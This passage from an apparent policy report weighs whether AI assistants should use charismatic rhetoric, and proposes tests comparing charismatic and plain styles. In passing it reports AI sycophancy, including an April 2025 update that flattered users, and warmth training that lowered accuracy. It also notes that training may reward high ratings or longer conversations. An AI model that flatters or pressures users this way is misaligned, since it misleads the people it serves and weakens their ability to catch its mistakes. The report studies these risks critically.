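where *p* is the share of advice that is right, *b* is the average benefit of following right advice and *h* is the average harm of following wrong advice. With 90% of the advice right, wrong advice would have to do more than nine times as much harm as right advice does good before charisma became a net loss. Study tips easily pass this test. Advice about medicines may not.

Charisma has much less of an advantage if it makes the assistant itself less accurate, as warmth training may have done in the larger Oxford models. If accuracy falls by five percentage points, so that only 850 people get good advice from the charismatic version, 595 of them follow it, compared with 540 for the plain version. But 105 people follow bad advice instead of 60. That is 55 more people helped and 45 more harmed, so the advantage disappears if following bad advice does only about 1.2 times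 as much harm as following good advice does good.

The assumed ten-point rise is also generous, because charisma did little to change what people did when they watched or read alone. Luettgau and colleagues found that many people already follow chatbots' advice, which leaves fewer for charisma to persuade.

Another argument for charisma is that no style is neutral. A developer who makes an assistant sound plain has still chosen a style that affects everyone who uses it, and is responsible for that choice. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to sound "more measured and grounded in tone". A dry, formal answer can also seem more authoritative than it should.

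That is true, but it doesn't make all styles equally risky. A reply that predicts success contains a claim that a plain reply doesn't, and that claim can be wrong. The argument is a better reason to test the plain style too than to prefer the charismatic one.

Adults may also reasonably choose the manner they like in an assistant, just as some people pay a personal trainer to shout at them. Refusing them a rousing assistant would be rather paternalistic. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", and OpenAI wants to let users change most of its rules.

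But people can like a manner without agreeing to all its effects. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described a sycophantic adviser as objective about as often as a disapproving one, so they could hardly have agreed to being flattered. A developer can partly solve this by telling users what tests of each style have found, for example that people using the charismatic version caught fewer mistakes. This works less well for children and for people who choose a style in a crisis.

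### One voice for hundreds of millions

A charismatic manager talks to a team, but a popular assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people, so even a very small effect on each of them adds up. If charisma made users one percentage point less likely to catch a mistake, and they encountered 10 million mistakes a day, they would miss 100,000 more daily. The mistakes could also have a common source because everyone consults the same model, whereas people who listen to different bad managers make different errors.

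The best reply is that the benefits add up in the same way, and that a single model is easier to inspect and correct than thousands of managers. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic update within days, and nobody could replace a bad school of management that quickly. However, the company has to notice the problem first, and the March version of the same model stayed in use for longer despite similar faults. Offering several styles would spread the risk somewhat, though all would still use the same underlying model.

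Scale also makes a developer's intent more important, because users can't see what an assistant's manner is for. Most people know that a car salesman earns a commission. But someone reading an assistant's encouragement can't tell whether its developer trained it to help people finish their work, to win high ratings or to lengthen conversations, because the replies might look the same on any given day.

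OpenAI has taken a small step towards solving this. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new Spec requires the model to answer fully and correctly when users ask how it used personal information from earlier chats. But this covers what the model knows about the user, not which signals its developer rewarded in training. The model might not know those signals and could easily give a plausible but wrong answer, but the developer could publish them. The published rulebooks state what the company intends, which is more than most human speakers disclose. After April 2025, it is also fair to ask whether training rewarded something else, and the rulebooks don't show that.

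The remaining objection follows from Bastardoz's account of charisma as a signal. A model can sound charismatic whether its answer is good or bad, so users can't use its charisma to judge whether to believe the answer.

One possible reply is to make the signal informative. Developers could train an assistant to express confidence only when it has grounds, so that it says "You can get there" after seeing three good practice papers and not before. If this worked, users would be right to take the assistant's confidence seriously. But the model would have to judge its own reliability fairly well, and the training would help only with tactics that make a claim. There is no obvious way to train a model to use fewer metaphors when its answer is likely to be wrong, and a model that could do this would do better to tell the user about its doubts.

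Users might also learn to ignore the charismatic style, at least where they find out which lively answers were wrong. But the style would then motivate them less too.

### Which tactics add pressure

These objections apply to some of the nine verbal tactics more than others. Some tactics mainly help people understand what the assistant is telling them, while others mainly press them to act. A rough way to sort them is to check whether deleting the tactic also deletes a claim. An explanation makes the same claim without its metaphor, though less vividly, but cutting "You can get there" from a reply removes a prediction.

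| Verbal tactic | Main function | Reason, or what makes it unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor, simile or analogy | Understanding | Explains something new through something familiar, but can suggest a false parallel |
| Contrast | Understanding | Shows what to avoid as well as what to do, but can hide other options |
| Three-part list | Unclear | Organises the points, but can make an incomplete answer seem complete |
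| Rhetorical question | Unclear | Directs attention to the point, but can assume the answer |
| Story or anecdote | Unclear | Gives a concrete case, but one moving case can outweigh better evidence |
| Sentiments of the group | Unclear | Can show that the assistant has understood, but may be a guess or an attempt to please |
| High goals | Pressure | Asks for more than the user proposed, unless the user wanted a target |
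| Moral conviction | Pressure | Makes refusing feel wrong |
| Confidence that listeners can reach the goals | Pressure | Makes success seem likely, often without evidence |

The sorting is this report's own judgement, since the experiments on charisma changed many tactics at once. It partly follows Bastardoz's division into framing and substance. Stories are the hardest to place. The starfish story, for example, explained why one letter was worth sending when thousands were needed, but it also made giving up feel rather heartless.

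The same tactic can inform or pressure a user, depending on how the assistant uses it. The simile in "Taking on this loan would be like tying a stone round your neck" mostly adds pressure. A confident statement can inform when it comes with a reason, as in "You got 80% on the last two papers, so a pass is likely." Pressure isn't always wrong. Someone who is about to drive home drunk needs an appeal to conscience more than a clear comparison of the options.

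### Training half of charisma

A cautious developer could train an assistant to use only the tactics that help people understand. It might have writers start with plain replies and add a metaphor or contrast wherever a reader would probably struggle. It would reject any rewrite that changed a fact, added a prediction or made a new moral judgement. The developer would also have to train a comparison model on the original replies, as Shi and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the style from that of the retraining.

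Training may not stay within these limits. Askell and colleagues believe that teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself. People who use striking metaphors may also tend to write with more certainty, so a model could learn both from the same examples. Developers could check by counting how often the model uses the tactics they left out of its training. If expressions of moral conviction and confidence rose along with metaphor, the training would have produced more charisma than intended.

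The milder version might also do very little, since nobody knows which parts of the Birmingham speech led workers to fill more envelopes. Metaphors and contrasts may make an assistant's explanations easier to follow without getting anyone to revise more. That would be enough for many questions, because someone who asks what a mortgage is doesn't need motivation.

The developer could offer the pressing tactics as a setting for people who want motivation. ChatGPT already lets users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, so this would be a modest extension. Turning the setting on would express the user's preference explicitly, unlike a thumbs-up. A plain default would matter because many people never change their settings.

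When a user chooses a style for one situation, the assistant should not assume they want it in others. Under the new Model Spec, according to KIberblick, GPT should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. A student who wants a pep talk before an exam may not want one while filling in a tax form. The assistant could also ask users again after a few weeks which style they want, since the friendly chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues lost much of their appeal within a month.

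Letting users choose their assistant's personality has an inherent weakness, because the people who most want an inspiring assistant may be the ones it influences most. If they are also the least likely to check its answers, an average across all users would understate the risk to them. Tests of a charismatic setting should therefore include people who would choose it and randomly assign some of them to the plain version.

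Before release, the developer should test accuracy on the same questions in both styles, including questions from users who are upset and mistaken, because the warm models did worst with them. The developer should also give test participants some right advice and some wrong advice, and record how often they follow each. If an assistant gets people to follow more of both, it is only more persuasive. A better assistant would raise only the share of people who follow right advice, or at least raise it much more than the share who follow wrong advice.

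Such tests need more people than most researchers have been able to recruit. A developer would need nearly 1,400 people for each version, with one planted mistake per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 30% in the share who catch the mistake. Engelbert and colleagues had 50 in each group. A company with millions of users could easily recruit enough people, although participants should consent, and researchers should plant only harmless mistakes and correct them afterwards.

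The developer also needs to decide beforehand how large a loss would stop the release. OpenAI had not done this for sycophancy in April 2025.
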